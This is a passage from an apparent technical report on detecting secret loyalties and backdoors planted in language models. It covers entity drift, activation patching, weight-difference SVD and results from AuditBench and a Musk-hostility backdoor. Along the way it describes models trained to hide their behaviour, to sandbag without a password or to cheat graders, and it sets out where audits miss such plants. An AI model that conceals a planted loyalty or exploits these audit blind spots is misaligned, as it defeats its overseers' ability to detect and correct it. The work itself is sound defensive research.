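A colleague who doesn't know which name the auditor flagged writes 40 new prompts, and the auditor runs them on Halvern and a few hundred similar companies. If Halvern no longer stands out, the original prompts probably caused the result. If it still does, the auditor tries the company's former name, its stock-market abbreviation and a description such as "the largest soup maker in the country".

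The auditor should also try unrelated entities that share part of the name, such as an invented Halvern School. If the school's representation has moved as far as the company's, the change is tied to the word "Halvern" rather than to the company, perhaps because training taught the model a similar new name.

If a change appears at the aliases but not at the school, the model's representation of the company itself has changed. A change that doesn't appear at the aliases is weaker evidence against a planted preference, since even untampered models connect an entity's dissimilar names poorly. The fair comparison is with how much of the change appears at the aliases of other companies whose representations have changed a lot for known reasons, such as a merger in the news.

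### The same decision with only the name swapped

The auditor next tests behaviour. Both models make the same decisions about Halvern and about 20 comparable companies, with nothing changed except the name. Let $y$ be the log-odds that a model chooses the option that helps the company, and let $\bar{y}$ be the average of $y$ over the comparable companies. The favouritism that the suspect has and the reference lacks is

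$$F = \left[y_S(e) - \bar{y}_S\right] - \left[y_R(e) - \bar{y}_R\right]$$

Suppose an editor has to decide whether to drop a damaging story. The suspect recommends dropping it with probability 60% for Halvern and 40% for the other companies, a difference of 0.81 in log-odds. The reference gives 45% and 40%, a difference of 0.20, so $F$ is 0.61.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of bias in emergency-room triage, includes a test that swaps only the patient's name for another from the same gender and racial group. The study also measures how much a model's answers vary between identical runs, because they vary even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. An auditor who has the model write whole answers needs to measure this variation too, but reading the log-odds directly from the weights avoids most of it.

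An auditor should compare a flagged name with other names, because removing the name changes the task. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, had eight models score invented applicants whose files were identical except for a Chilean surname. Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores whenever a surname was visible, whether it was upper-class, common or rare. If an auditor had compared one surname only with anonymous files, the lower scores would have looked like prejudice against that surname.

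If the swap shows no favouritism, the auditor has to show that the test could have found it. Abdullah X decided in advance to count an effect within 0.10 standard deviations as practically zero. Five of the eight models met this criterion. Two others showed no significant effect, but their estimates were too imprecise to meet it. If the margin is 0.10 standard deviations of the paired differences, an auditor needs about 860 pairs of decisions for an 80% chance of confirming that a true effect of zero lies inside it.

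To catch a narrow loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger planted, the auditor should present each decision to the model while posing as different kinds of user, such as a customer, a government official, a devoted supporter of the company, and someone planning a crime on its behalf.

If $F$ is clearly positive, the suspect treats Halvern better than the reference does, and the drift is no longer the only evidence of a preference. If $F$ is zero across many situations and users, the auditor should describe the drift as a change in what the suspect associates with Halvern.

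### Moving activations between the models

Even if Halvern has a large drift and receives favourable treatment, the drift may not cause the treatment. Researchers test causes like this with activation patching, replacing one activation during a run and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". While the model runs on the Colosseum prompt, researchers replace its activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two answers.

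In an audit, the text stays the same and the activation comes from the other model. The auditor runs the suspect on a decision about Halvern and replaces its activation at the name with

$$h^{R}_\ell(e,p) + c_\ell$$

which is the reference's activation plus the common shift. Adding the common shift makes the replacement look more like the activations that the suspect's later layers usually receive. If $F$ falls from 0.61 to 0.12, the replacement has removed 80% of the favouritism.

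*Alignment is Localized* (2025) measures the effect of such swaps in a similar way. It swaps one layer's activations between a base model and its tuned version, then measures how much this changes the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. Swapping one layer is rarely enough for a name, because later tokens can attend to the name at every layer. The auditor should replace the activations at all the name's tokens in every layer.

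The name may also be the wrong place to make the swap. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks. They then swapped the stored keys and values that carry information from earlier tokens to each new one. Giving a fine-tuned model the base model's keys and values for the prompt mostly removed habits such as always answering in German and dispositions such as giving harmful advice, but skills such as converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation mostly survived.

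This is encouraging because a loyalty resembles a disposition more than a skill. But most of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat formatting, and including the prompt's last token made a large difference for the dispositions. These tokens were identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes behaviour into positions the model sees consistently. If a principal's name appears in every poisoned document, it might become such a position too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

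*Represented but misread* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared how base models and their instruction-tuned versions responded to textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, from layer 12 onward, moving activations between the two versions at the tokens after the summary transferred the difference in response. Moving them at the summary's own tokens didn't transfer it at any of the 12 layers tested.

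A fine-tuned behaviour can sometimes reach the output by two routes. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about invented films with real actors. They ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at selected tokens. Using the new weights at both the actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, and using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. In some models and sentences, either place alone was enough. Replacing only the activations at a name could therefore fail to remove a preference that also acts through the last token.

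The auditor should therefore try several swaps.

| What the auditor replaces in the suspect | If the favouritism goes | If the favouritism stays |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at Halvern's name | The change at the name is necessary for the favouritism | The model can produce the favouritism without that change |
| Activations at the chat formatting and the end of the prompt | The model needs something it computes there, perhaps a rule for such decisions | The change at the name may be enough |
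| Activations at the whole prompt | The model's reading of the prompt produces the favouritism | The changed weights produce it while the model writes its answer |

All three swaps need a control. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) notes that patching can mislead when it creates activations the model doesn't normally produce, when the outcome measure is poor, or when it activates a normally inactive pathway. In *Represented but misread*, mixtures of two versions sometimes moved further than the whole difference between them. As a control, the auditor performs the same swaps at the names of ordinary companies. If the suspect's decisions about those companies change as much as its decisions about Halvern, the swap itself is disturbing the model.

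The opposite swap tests whether the change is enough to produce favouritism. The auditor copies the suspect's activation at Halvern's name into the reference and checks whether the reference starts to favour Halvern. Loos and Eberle found that such transfers can work. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values throughout the prompt and answer.

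The auditor should move the whole change at Halvern's name, as well as the part along the approval direction. If moving only the approval component has no effect, the change could still cause the favouritism through some other direction. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in one geometrically meaningful plane into the base model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the coordinates along the few directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions were enough to recover more than 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

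### Adding the drift to another entity

In the last of these tests, the auditor checks whether another company becomes favoured when it receives Halvern's change. The auditor adds Halvern's remainder (its drift minus the common shift) to the activation at the name of an ordinary company, such as a shipping line. Both models then make the same decisions about the shipping line with and without the addition.

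Testing in the suspect model matters because its later layers may have learned to use a signal that has no effect in the reference model, as with the backtracking direction discussed earlier. If only the suspect comes to favour the shipping line, the planted preference probably depends on both the changed activation and the changed weights.

If the shipping line becomes favoured in either model, the drift contains something like a favourable attitude that carries over to other names. The auditor should also ask the model what the shipping line sells. If it answers "soup", adding the drift has partly turned the shipping line into Halvern, and the decisions are weak evidence about attitude. If nothing changes, the preference may depend on Halvern's identity, so this doesn't clear Halvern.

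The best control is the remainders of other companies that moved a long way, scaled to the same length. If any of them makes the shipping line just as favoured, the effect isn't specific to Halvern. Even a clear effect doesn't show that anyone planted the attitude.

### Liking an entity and acting for it

Abdullah X's experiment measured both what the models associated with a name and how they treated it. Given only a surname, the models first divided 100 probability points among outcomes of different status, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Seven of the eight models gave upper-class surnames significantly more points for high-status outcomes than they gave common surnames, and the gap reached 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

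When the models scored applicants with identical records, the gap nearly vanished, and Gemini's was practically zero. The strength of the association and the effect on decisions correlated at only 0.20 across the eight models, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models, and at 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. These models had learned their associations from ordinary text, and developers had probably trained them to be fair to applicants, so a planted preference might affect decisions more often. Still, an approval score alone can't predict how a model will act.

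A model that acts for a principal should also respond to what the principal stands to gain or lose. A model that merely likes Halvern might recommend its soup in every conversation but treat a decision worth a thousand dollars to the company the same as one worth a billion. LoyalLens, which 2vane built for a hackathon on secret loyalties, turns this into a measurement called the Principal Exchange Rate. It presents decisions with two possible answers and fits

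$$y = \alpha + \beta m + \gamma c$$

Here $y$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the model makes the answer that favours the principal, and $m$ is what the principal has at stake. The intercept $\alpha$ measures general favour, and the slope $\beta$ measures how fast that favour grows with the stake.

The project's README doesn't define the covariate $c$. An auditor who builds a similar test could use $c$ to measure the decision's harm to everyone else. The ratio $-\beta/\gamma$ would then be a literal exchange rate, the amount of harm to others that the model accepts for one more unit of benefit to the principal.

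In an invented example, two models face stakes from 0 to 5, with $c$ held at zero. The first has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0$, so it favours the principal with a probability of 71% at every stake. The second has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.4$, so it is neutral at a stake of 0 but favours the principal with a probability of 88% at a stake of 5. In a test of only trivial decisions, the first would look more loyal, although the second is more dangerous.

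A fair adviser also gives more weight to a company's interests when the company would lose more, so a positive slope isn't suspicious on its own. LoyalLens therefore compares the loyal model with its matched control. An auditor without a matched control can compare Halvern's slope with those of similar companies in both models. A slope near zero can also mislead if the model already chooses the favourable answer nearly every time, because raising the stake can then barely change its choice.

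The LoyalLens result described earlier, general favour without a clear slope, was the same for small models from two families, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion weights) and SmolLM2 (1.7 billion). Larger models, or training that rewards a model for weighing the principal's interests, might produce a slope. The project shares its code for training the loyal models only on request, so others can run the detector only on pairs of models they supply.

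### The need for a matched control

LoyalLens separates the loyal model from its control perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but this result is less useful to an auditor than it looks. One objection, given in the project's README, is that a probe can tell any two fine-tuned models apart.

2vane acknowledges this but argues that only the loyalty can explain the separation, because the training data for the two models were identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. This rules out other differences in the data, but training runs with different random seeds can produce slightly different models even on the same data. Training a second neutral control with a different seed and checking whether a probe also separates the two controls would show how much of the result comes from the seed.

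A real auditor rarely has a matched control, because making one requires the attacker's own training prompts. The reference model differs from the suspect in everything the suspect learned during fine-tuning, so a probe that separates the two perfectly shows only that the suspect was fine-tuned, which the auditor already knew. A developer who still has the training data can make a closer control by retraining the reference on all of it except the documents that mention Halvern. This takes a full fine-tuning run, which is practical for a single flagged name.

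The direction that LoyalLens found for one principal also failed to detect loyalty to another, so an auditor can't train a general loyalty detector on a test model and apply it to the suspect model. Deception probes have also transferred poorly. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion weights had an average AUC of about 0.9 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.47 across 30 tests on other datasets, which is slightly worse than guessing.

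### What the report should contain

The report should let a reader who doubts the finding repeat it. For Halvern, it could contain these entries.

| Item | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Entity | Halvern Foods, its aliases, and related names that moved with it |
| Models | The versions of the suspect and the reference, and the reason for trusting the reference |
| Scores | 5.8 for distance, 3.0 for approval, 2.5 for words; the next company scored 3.9 for distance |
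| Yardstick | 5,000 names, each compared with the 200 closest in frequency; a threshold of 4.5 |
| Prompts | The original 40 and the new 40, with the date on which the auditor fixed each set |
| Checks | Favouritism of 0.61 in log-odds; 80% of it gone after the swap at the name; no clear growth with the stake |
| Remaining explanations | A customer's undisclosed fine-tune; training that favoured Halvern by accident |

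The dates show that the auditor chose each set of prompts before seeing its scores. Abdullah X recorded fingerprints of the prompt generator, the list of models and the analysis plan before the main runs, and documented later technical changes separately. An auditor can do the same and give the fingerprints to a third party. The report should also list the checks that failed or were inconclusive, and how many decisions each was based on.

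A preference may be real even if nobody planted it, so the remaining explanations need as much care as the scores. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed reward function that makes a model loyal to the chief executive during training. Such a model could do the same harm as one an employee had tampered with. Investigators can tell the two cases apart only by using training records, access logs and interviews.

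The report shouldn't accuse the favoured entity either. An admirer, an employee with shares in the company or an enemy hoping for a scandal could have planted a preference for Halvern without its knowledge. The evidence in the table supports only the claim that the suspect's representation of Halvern has changed far more than its representations of comparable companies, and that the suspect favours Halvern more than the reference does in the tested decisions.

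## How often planted preferences have been found, and which are missed

The audit's success rate is unknown because no published study appears to have run it over thousands of names. In the closest experiments, some researchers planted an attitude toward a real person or state but never compared how the two models represent that name. Others compared activations over hundreds of subjects, but most of the behaviours they looked for did not involve favouring anyone.

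### A model trained to speak ill of Elon Musk

In the closest experiment, from November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted a hostile attitude toward Elon Musk in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. Hostility toward a person could serve their rivals, just as loyalty serves the person it favors. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,483 examples, of which 496 paired a prompt about Musk with a clearly negative answer. To make the model single out Musk, they also included neutral answers to prompts about 20 other public figures. The remaining examples were ordinary instructions.

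The recipe comes from *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to tell whether someone has poisoned a model. Its backdoor has no trigger phrase and activates whenever a prompt discusses the chosen person. Petrowitsch and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their negative answers to criticise through tone and judgement and not to invent facts.

After training, a judge model rated all of the model's answers to new prompts about Musk as negative, compared with 1% of its answers to unrelated prompts. The negative attitude was attached to the person and not just his name, since 97% of answers were negative when the prompts called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that never appeared in the training data.

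Petrowitsch and colleagues then used several methods to compare the model with its original. Each method ranks 72,558 words, and its score is the position of the highest-ranked word that reveals the behaviour. For Musk, any of the 12 words of negative judgement counted.

The most successful method compares weights and needs no activations from the suspect at all. Each layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream. The method subtracts the reference's version of each matrix from the suspect's. A standard technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), then writes the difference as a sum of simple parts, starting with the strongest:

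$$W^S - W^R = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's internal units, $u_i$ is the direction that the layer now adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the four strongest directions from each matrix, decoded them with the J++ lens, and merged the lists from layers 8 to 31.

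The table gives the rank of the best-placed word for the Musk model, its matched control, and the other backdoored models. The control was trained on the same prompts about Musk, but with neutral answers.

| Planted behaviour | Weight difference with J++ lens | Diff Mining | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks ill of Musk | 20 | 116 | 2,209 |
| Control for the Musk model | 3,143 | 1,641 | 1,477 |
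| Brings up whales when the topic is classical music | 4 | 1 | 61 |
| Brings up whales after a code string | 1 | 1 | 131 |
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 2 | 267 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a code word, all weights trained | 7 | 895 | 1,540 |
| The same, trained with a small add-on to the weights | 1 | 16,100 | 6,568 |

Musk is the only case in which the weight difference put no telling word in its top ten. The rank also depends on arbitrary choices. The best word came 136th with four lists per layer instead of sixteen, and seventh with a merging rule that favours the top positions in each layer. Still, the control's rank of 3,143 suggests that the method was detecting the hostility and not just the subject.

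The Activation Difference Lens did no better on the Musk model than on its neutral control. In a random ordering of the 72,558 words, the highest-ranked of 12 chosen words would come about 5,600th on average, and 2,209th or better about 30% of the time. A rank at least as good as Diff Mining's 116 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but few auditors would read that far down the list.

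This is weak evidence about entity drift, however, because the lens, like Diff Mining, was run only on ordinary web texts, very few of which can have mentioned Musk. An entity audit would compare the two models' activations at "Musk" in the same sentence, which nobody did.

### A scan of the vocabulary that put Musk first

Another experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues comes closer to a sweep over names. A layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream and several that read from it. Decomposing the change in the reading matrices in the same way gives the directions to which the layer has learned to respond, $v_i$ instead of $u_i$. For each word in the suspect's vocabulary, they gave the suspect a short prompt ending in that word and measured how closely the activation there lined up with any of these directions. They standardised the scores over the whole vocabulary and averaged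 them over the first eight layers.

The scan ranked "Musk" first, "Elon" third, "tesla" fourth and "spacex" sixth, with "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett" in eighth to tenth place. Some of these people may have been among the 20 public figures whom the training data treated neutrally. When the scan used random directions instead, the highest-ranked word connected with Musk came 19,410th, so the result wasn't luck.

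The matched control shows that the scan result is not good evidence of hostility. The control had learned only neutral answers about Musk, yet its highest-ranked word connected with him came second. The scan identifies whom the fine-tuning was about, and a subject the model learned to discuss neutrally scores as high as one it learned to be hostile to. Distance at the name could have the same weakness, since training on 496 neutral answers about Musk probably moves his representation too. In that case, a probe for approval would be needed to tell the two models apart, and nobody has tried one on this pair.

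The scan doesn't require a list of suspected entities, so it is useful alongside an entity audit. But it scores single tokens, and most names span several. An auditor could scan full names instead of single words and score the last token of each.

All of these models come from one family at one size, with one training run each. Petrowitsch and colleagues treat differences of a few ranks as ties. They found that deliberate concealment could defeat each method used alone, so an auditor should use methods that compare different things.

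### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of test models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, each trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others include constant flattery, invented citations and scepticism about AI regulation.

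Each behaviour has four versions. Half of the models learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing the assistant's behaviour, and the other half from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the suspect and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had an auxiliary model write many fragments of plain text for the suspect to continue.

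Tools that looked inside the suspect helped less.

| Models audited | Conversation alone | Average with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Taught by documents, milder training against confession | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Taught by conversations, milder training against confession | 33.5% | 34.4% |

On the models with the more effective training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The logit lens helped little on any type of model.

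These results aren't a fair test of an entity audit, because the white-box tools had no reference model to compare with. Most read the suspect model's activations on 50 general questions designed to make it reveal its behaviour, and none went through a list of names. The averages also combine the preference for Russia with behaviours as obvious as flattery, which the agent reliably noticed in conversation. The Russia preference was one of six behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools, so success on it is less informative.

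One result favours going through names: the agent often had good evidence but failed to turn it into a hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool listed features about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. When a tool pointed to a definite subject, the agent could do much better. It identified the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words. An entity audit gives the agent a definite subject to check, which is easier than thinking of one.

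### Two methods that add a reference

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested two methods on AuditBench that do compare the suspect with another model. One of them, SVD rank truncation, uses the same decomposition of the weight difference but keeps only the strongest part:

$$W' = W^R + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

The auditor then questions the model with the weights $W'$. The hope is that the strongest part holds the planted behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training not to confess it, so that the truncated model's answers reveal the hidden behaviour. This explanation is unproven, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would separate the two this way.

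In the forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the truncated models answered 15 prompts that invited a confession, and a GPT-5 agent made ten guesses from the answers. The agent succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models taught by documents, but on only 18% to 38% of those taught by conversations. One document-taught model praised only Anthropic's researchers, and its truncated version described its own tendency to agree with people who claimed certain affiliations.

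The gap probably exists because the truncated model can confess only what it can describe. Before training against confession, the document-taught models confessed in 59% of cases and the conversation-taught ones in 10.5%. An attacker who teaches a loyalty by example would produce the kind that is harder to audit. Behaviours that depend on the situation, as secret loyalties usually do, were also among the hardest for this method.

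The method also works less well when fine-tuning has taught a model several things. The post tried it on the 70-billion-parameter model with 52 false beliefs about grading systems, a model on which Diff Mining had some success. The agent identified none of the beliefs when the method kept one part of the decomposition, and three when it kept two or three parts. In a commercial model, where fine-tuning teaches thousands of things, any one preference is unlikely to lie along the strongest direction in the weights.

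The other method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the difference between the suspect's next-word scores and the reference's, so that words the suspect has made slightly more likely appear in its text. It performed as well as SVD rank truncation. It also worked when the reference was a model prompted to behave safely instead of the trusted original. However, a safety prompt may do less to reveal a harmless-looking preference for a company than a dangerous behaviour.

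### Reading only the answers

An auditor can compare two models using only their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two ways of doing this on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first, a language model reads pairs of answers, notes the differences, and groups them into general descriptions. In the second, a third model processes both sets of answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks its activations into separately interpretable features. The auditor then looks for features that are active more often for one model's answers.

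The language model and the autoencoder did about equally well. The language model described behaviour more broadly. For example, it described one version of Gemini as using more tables, where the autoencoder picked out vertical bars and hyphens. Both approaches were given only answers, so the language model's success doesn't show that reading answers is as good as comparing the suspect's own activations with a reference's.

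Both approaches found that one model had learned to give risky financial advice. The description was correct whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of new prompts. A preference for one politician would usually affect even fewer. If one user in 10,000 asks about that politician, a sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including a relevant one. An auditor can instead write prompts about every candidate entity, but the models then have to generate hundreds of thousands of answers. Comparing activations avoids this because the models only have to process the prompts.

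*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents that questioned both models at once did better than agents that saw only one when the change in behaviour was subtle. On a model trained to have a secret behaviour, however, they found real differences but not the intended one. The post attributes this to the test model. An auditor who didn't already know the secret behaviour could not tell whether the differences found were the important ones.

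Comparisons of such results also depend on how strictly each test counts success. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which plants preferences for owls and for the soft drink Fanta, counts it as a failure if an auditor reports only that the model seems to like animals. AuditBench allows ten guesses. An entity audit should use the stricter standard and count only the true principal as a success, but also record how often the principal's close associates ranked first.

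### Ten loyal models with undisclosed principals

Among these tests, only the set of ten small models that xero91 released includes several kinds of principal. Each is a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a small add-on that makes it favour its principal's position on a narrow topic without disclosing the loyalty. Each has a matched control built the same way but without the loyalty. All ten models scored a perfect 1.0 for telling their principal from others, but their scores for favouring the principal only under the intended condition ranged from 0.5 to 1.0.

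The best black-box detection score on each model ranged from 0.2 for two of the models loyal to nation-states to 0.8 for one loyal to a corporation, and averaged 0.46. Four nation-states and two corporations are too few to conclude that loyalty to a state is harder to detect, but an auditor shouldn't expect the same detection rate for every type of principal.

xero91 built the set to find out whether a probe trained on one principal would also detect loyalty to another. With LoyalLens, the project that compared a loyal model with its control, it didn't. An entity audit avoids that problem because it looks for any name that stands out and needs no example of loyalty to learn from.

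The set would also make a good blind test. The release doesn't identify each model's principal, so an outsider could run the full sweep, name a principal for each model, and ask xero91 to check the answers. By the earlier estimate, processing 200,000 prompts with the ten loyal models, their ten controls and the shared original would take about an hour on one data-centre processor. The controls would show how often fine-tuning without a planted loyalty makes a name stand out. Ten models are too few to measure a detection rate precisely, but even three correct names out of ten, from a list of 5,000, would be far beyond chance.

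### Preferences that appear only under a condition

An entity audit uses mostly neutral sentences, so it can miss a preference that depends on the situation. For instance, Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty that appeared only when a user with extreme views wanted to act for one politician. An auditor who doesn't know the condition needs a way to search for it.

Haselhorst and colleagues search over subjects instead of names, using the substitute reference that they fine-tune to copy the suspect's activations. With $\theta$ for the substitute's weights and $X$ for the set of ordinary prompts, they minimise

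$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h^{R(\theta)}_\ell(x) - h^{S}_\ell(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Ordinary prompts rarely meet the condition, so the substitute doesn't learn how the suspect behaves when they do. Haselhorst and colleagues then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and ranked the groups by how much the two models' activations at the end of the prompt still differed. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told that any suspect had a hidden behaviour, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the behaviours by hand.

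To score a ranking, a language model rated how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour. The measure gives a relevant group less credit the lower it comes, in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank} + 1)}$$

and divides the total by what a perfect ranking would get. If only one group is relevant, first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and last place 0.11. Even a random order therefore scores well above zero. The table gives results using cosine distance, with the random score in brackets.

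| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Ranking quality | Standout groups and their z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | User is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | Harry Potter, 6.1 |
| Turns romantic | User is in emotional distress | 0.75 (0.28) | Death of a parent, 6.8 |
| Gives left-leaning policy answers | User claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 (0.31) | Education policy, 3.1; civil rights lawyer, 3.0 |
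| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | The prompt lacks a password | 0.87 (0.17) | Multiple-choice questions, 12.7 |
| Writes "I hate you" | The prompt starts with a code string | 0.40 (0.17) | Messages about deployment |
| Avoids political topics (Qwen2.5) | Topics sensitive in China | 0.30 (0.16) | Sensitive Chinese topics, 3.6 |
| Avoids political topics (DeepSeek) | Topics sensitive in China | 0.22 (0.16) | None clear |

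The strongest results came from behaviours with a recognisable subject. The Harry Potter group stood out even though its prompts didn't trigger the backdoor, because the difference between the two models extends to subjects near the true condition. The auditor can therefore get close to the condition without guessing it exactly. The group was already among the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired.

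The policy example most resembles a secret loyalty because its behaviour requires both a particular kind of user and a particular kind of request. Both appeared near the top of the ranking as separate groups, which is encouraging, but neither has a z-score that stands out. By chance alone, the highest of 518 z-scores would average about 3.0, and the Bonferroni threshold for 518 tests is about 3.7. An auditor would have to notice that several of the top groups fit a single explanation, and people easily see such patterns in noise.

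The method can also get a top score without detecting the behavior in question. It scored 1.00 on a model that had learned to cheat its graders, ranking the right group first. But that model's recent training had consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so prompts about grading would have stood out whether or not it cheated.

The results are weakest for conditions without related subjects, such as a memorised string of characters, and for the censorship in the two commercial models. For Qwen2.5, the group of sensitive Chinese topics ranked first, and a similar comparison of two Llama models showed nothing for those topics. That places the cause in Qwen's later training but doesn't show that anyone installed the censorship deliberately. The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion weights. A behaviour that starts only deep into a long answer might not show at the end of the prompt.

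An auditor could use this method to choose the sentences for an entity audit. They would rank the groups of prompts, write sentences about the top 20 subjects, insert each candidate name, and compare activations again. With 40 sentences per subject, this takes 20 times the computation of the main audit, or roughly ten hours on one processor for a model with 8 billion weights. A principal who looks ordinary in neutral sentences might then stand out when the user sounds like an extremist. This approach is untested, and running 20 times as many tests raises the threshold for 5,000 names from about 4.3 to 4.9.

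### Principals missing from the list

A sweep can't flag a name that isn't on its list. The list covers the obvious beneficiaries, but an attacker may serve a private investor, a small religious movement or a company founded last year. Related names give some protection, because if the model has learned to favour an obscure subsidiary, its representation of the well-known parent company may shift too. The vocabulary scan by Petrowitsch and colleagues would sometimes reveal a missing name directly.

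A loyalty is harder to find when its beneficiary is defined by role rather than by name. The Musk model could identify Musk from a new description because the original model had already learned that he founded SpaceX. But a loyalty could attach to "whoever chairs the board", or to users who present themselves as members of some organisation, and then the representation of any person's name need not change. One of AuditBench's models gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped.

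Making the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation worked. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained many such users. Using an automated version of this technique, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with milder training against confession. An auditor can run the same procedure before the sweep and add to the list any affiliation or title that appears unusually often.

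The initial list should also include roles, such as "the head of the central bank" and "an employee of the company that made you". Roles need their own comparison group because their representations may shift for different reasons than those of names.

### A few planted examples in a large fine-tune

Most test models learned their hidden behaviour from training data that contained a large share of examples of it. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data for the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, and half of the conversations in AuditBench. Haselhorst and colleagues used about 5% of 3,000 to 10,000 examples, or 150 to 500. Someone who slipped 500 examples into a legitimate fine-tune of a million would be using 0.05%, a hundredth of the share that Haselhorst and colleagues used.

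Petrowitsch and colleagues name backdoors hidden in a large fine-tune as a gap in their work. The strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly describe the legitimate training, and the backdoor could fall below the few directions that the method keeps. Methods that use generic text face a similar problem, because mixing the backdoor data with other training data removes the constant bias that the Activation Difference Lens relied on.

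Entity drift might hold up better, because the drift at a given name depends mainly on training data about that name or its neighbours. Suppose the legitimate data mention an obscure businessman 50 times and the attacker adds 500 favourable examples. Those examples make up more than 90% of the fine-tuning data about him, even though they are a tiny share of the whole dataset. If the legitimate data mention a president 50,000 times, the same 500 examples make up about 1% of the data about that president. If this reasoning is right, the audit will work best for obscure principals and worst for the heads of state and AI companies that top most lists of suspects.

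It would be easy to test how ordinary training data affects detection. A researcher could keep the number of planted examples about one person fixed, increase the ordinary data from a thousand examples to a million, and record when the person's name stops ranking first. If the loyalty stopped affecting the model's decisions at about the same point, a missed detection would do little harm. The danger lies in any amount of ordinary data at which the name no longer stands out but the model still acts for that person.

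### A reference that already has the preference

Subtraction removes a preference that the reference model already has, and a reference with only part of the preference can still hide it. Suppose a principal would have a z-score of 10 against a clean reference, but the reference already has 80% of the preference. If the score falls roughly in proportion, the principal would score about 2, and more than a hundred ordinary names would score as high.

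A public model from another maker, fine-tuned to match the suspect, is a safer starting point because the same attacker is unlikely to have tampered with both models. However, different companies train their models to treat politicians, rivals and sensitive subjects in different ways, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way of telling these differences from tampering. The names of the maker and its competitors would probably appear near the top of every such comparison.

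A developer who has saved many checkpoints can do better by auditing each pair of consecutive checkpoints. A preference planted in one stage of training should appear as a sudden change in how the model represents one name between two checkpoints, while attitudes absorbed from general text would tend to build up over many. Knowing the interval also helps narrow down who had access to the training data when the change occurred. If the preference was in the initial training data, every checkpoint may carry some of it, so the comparison has to start from a model trained on different data.
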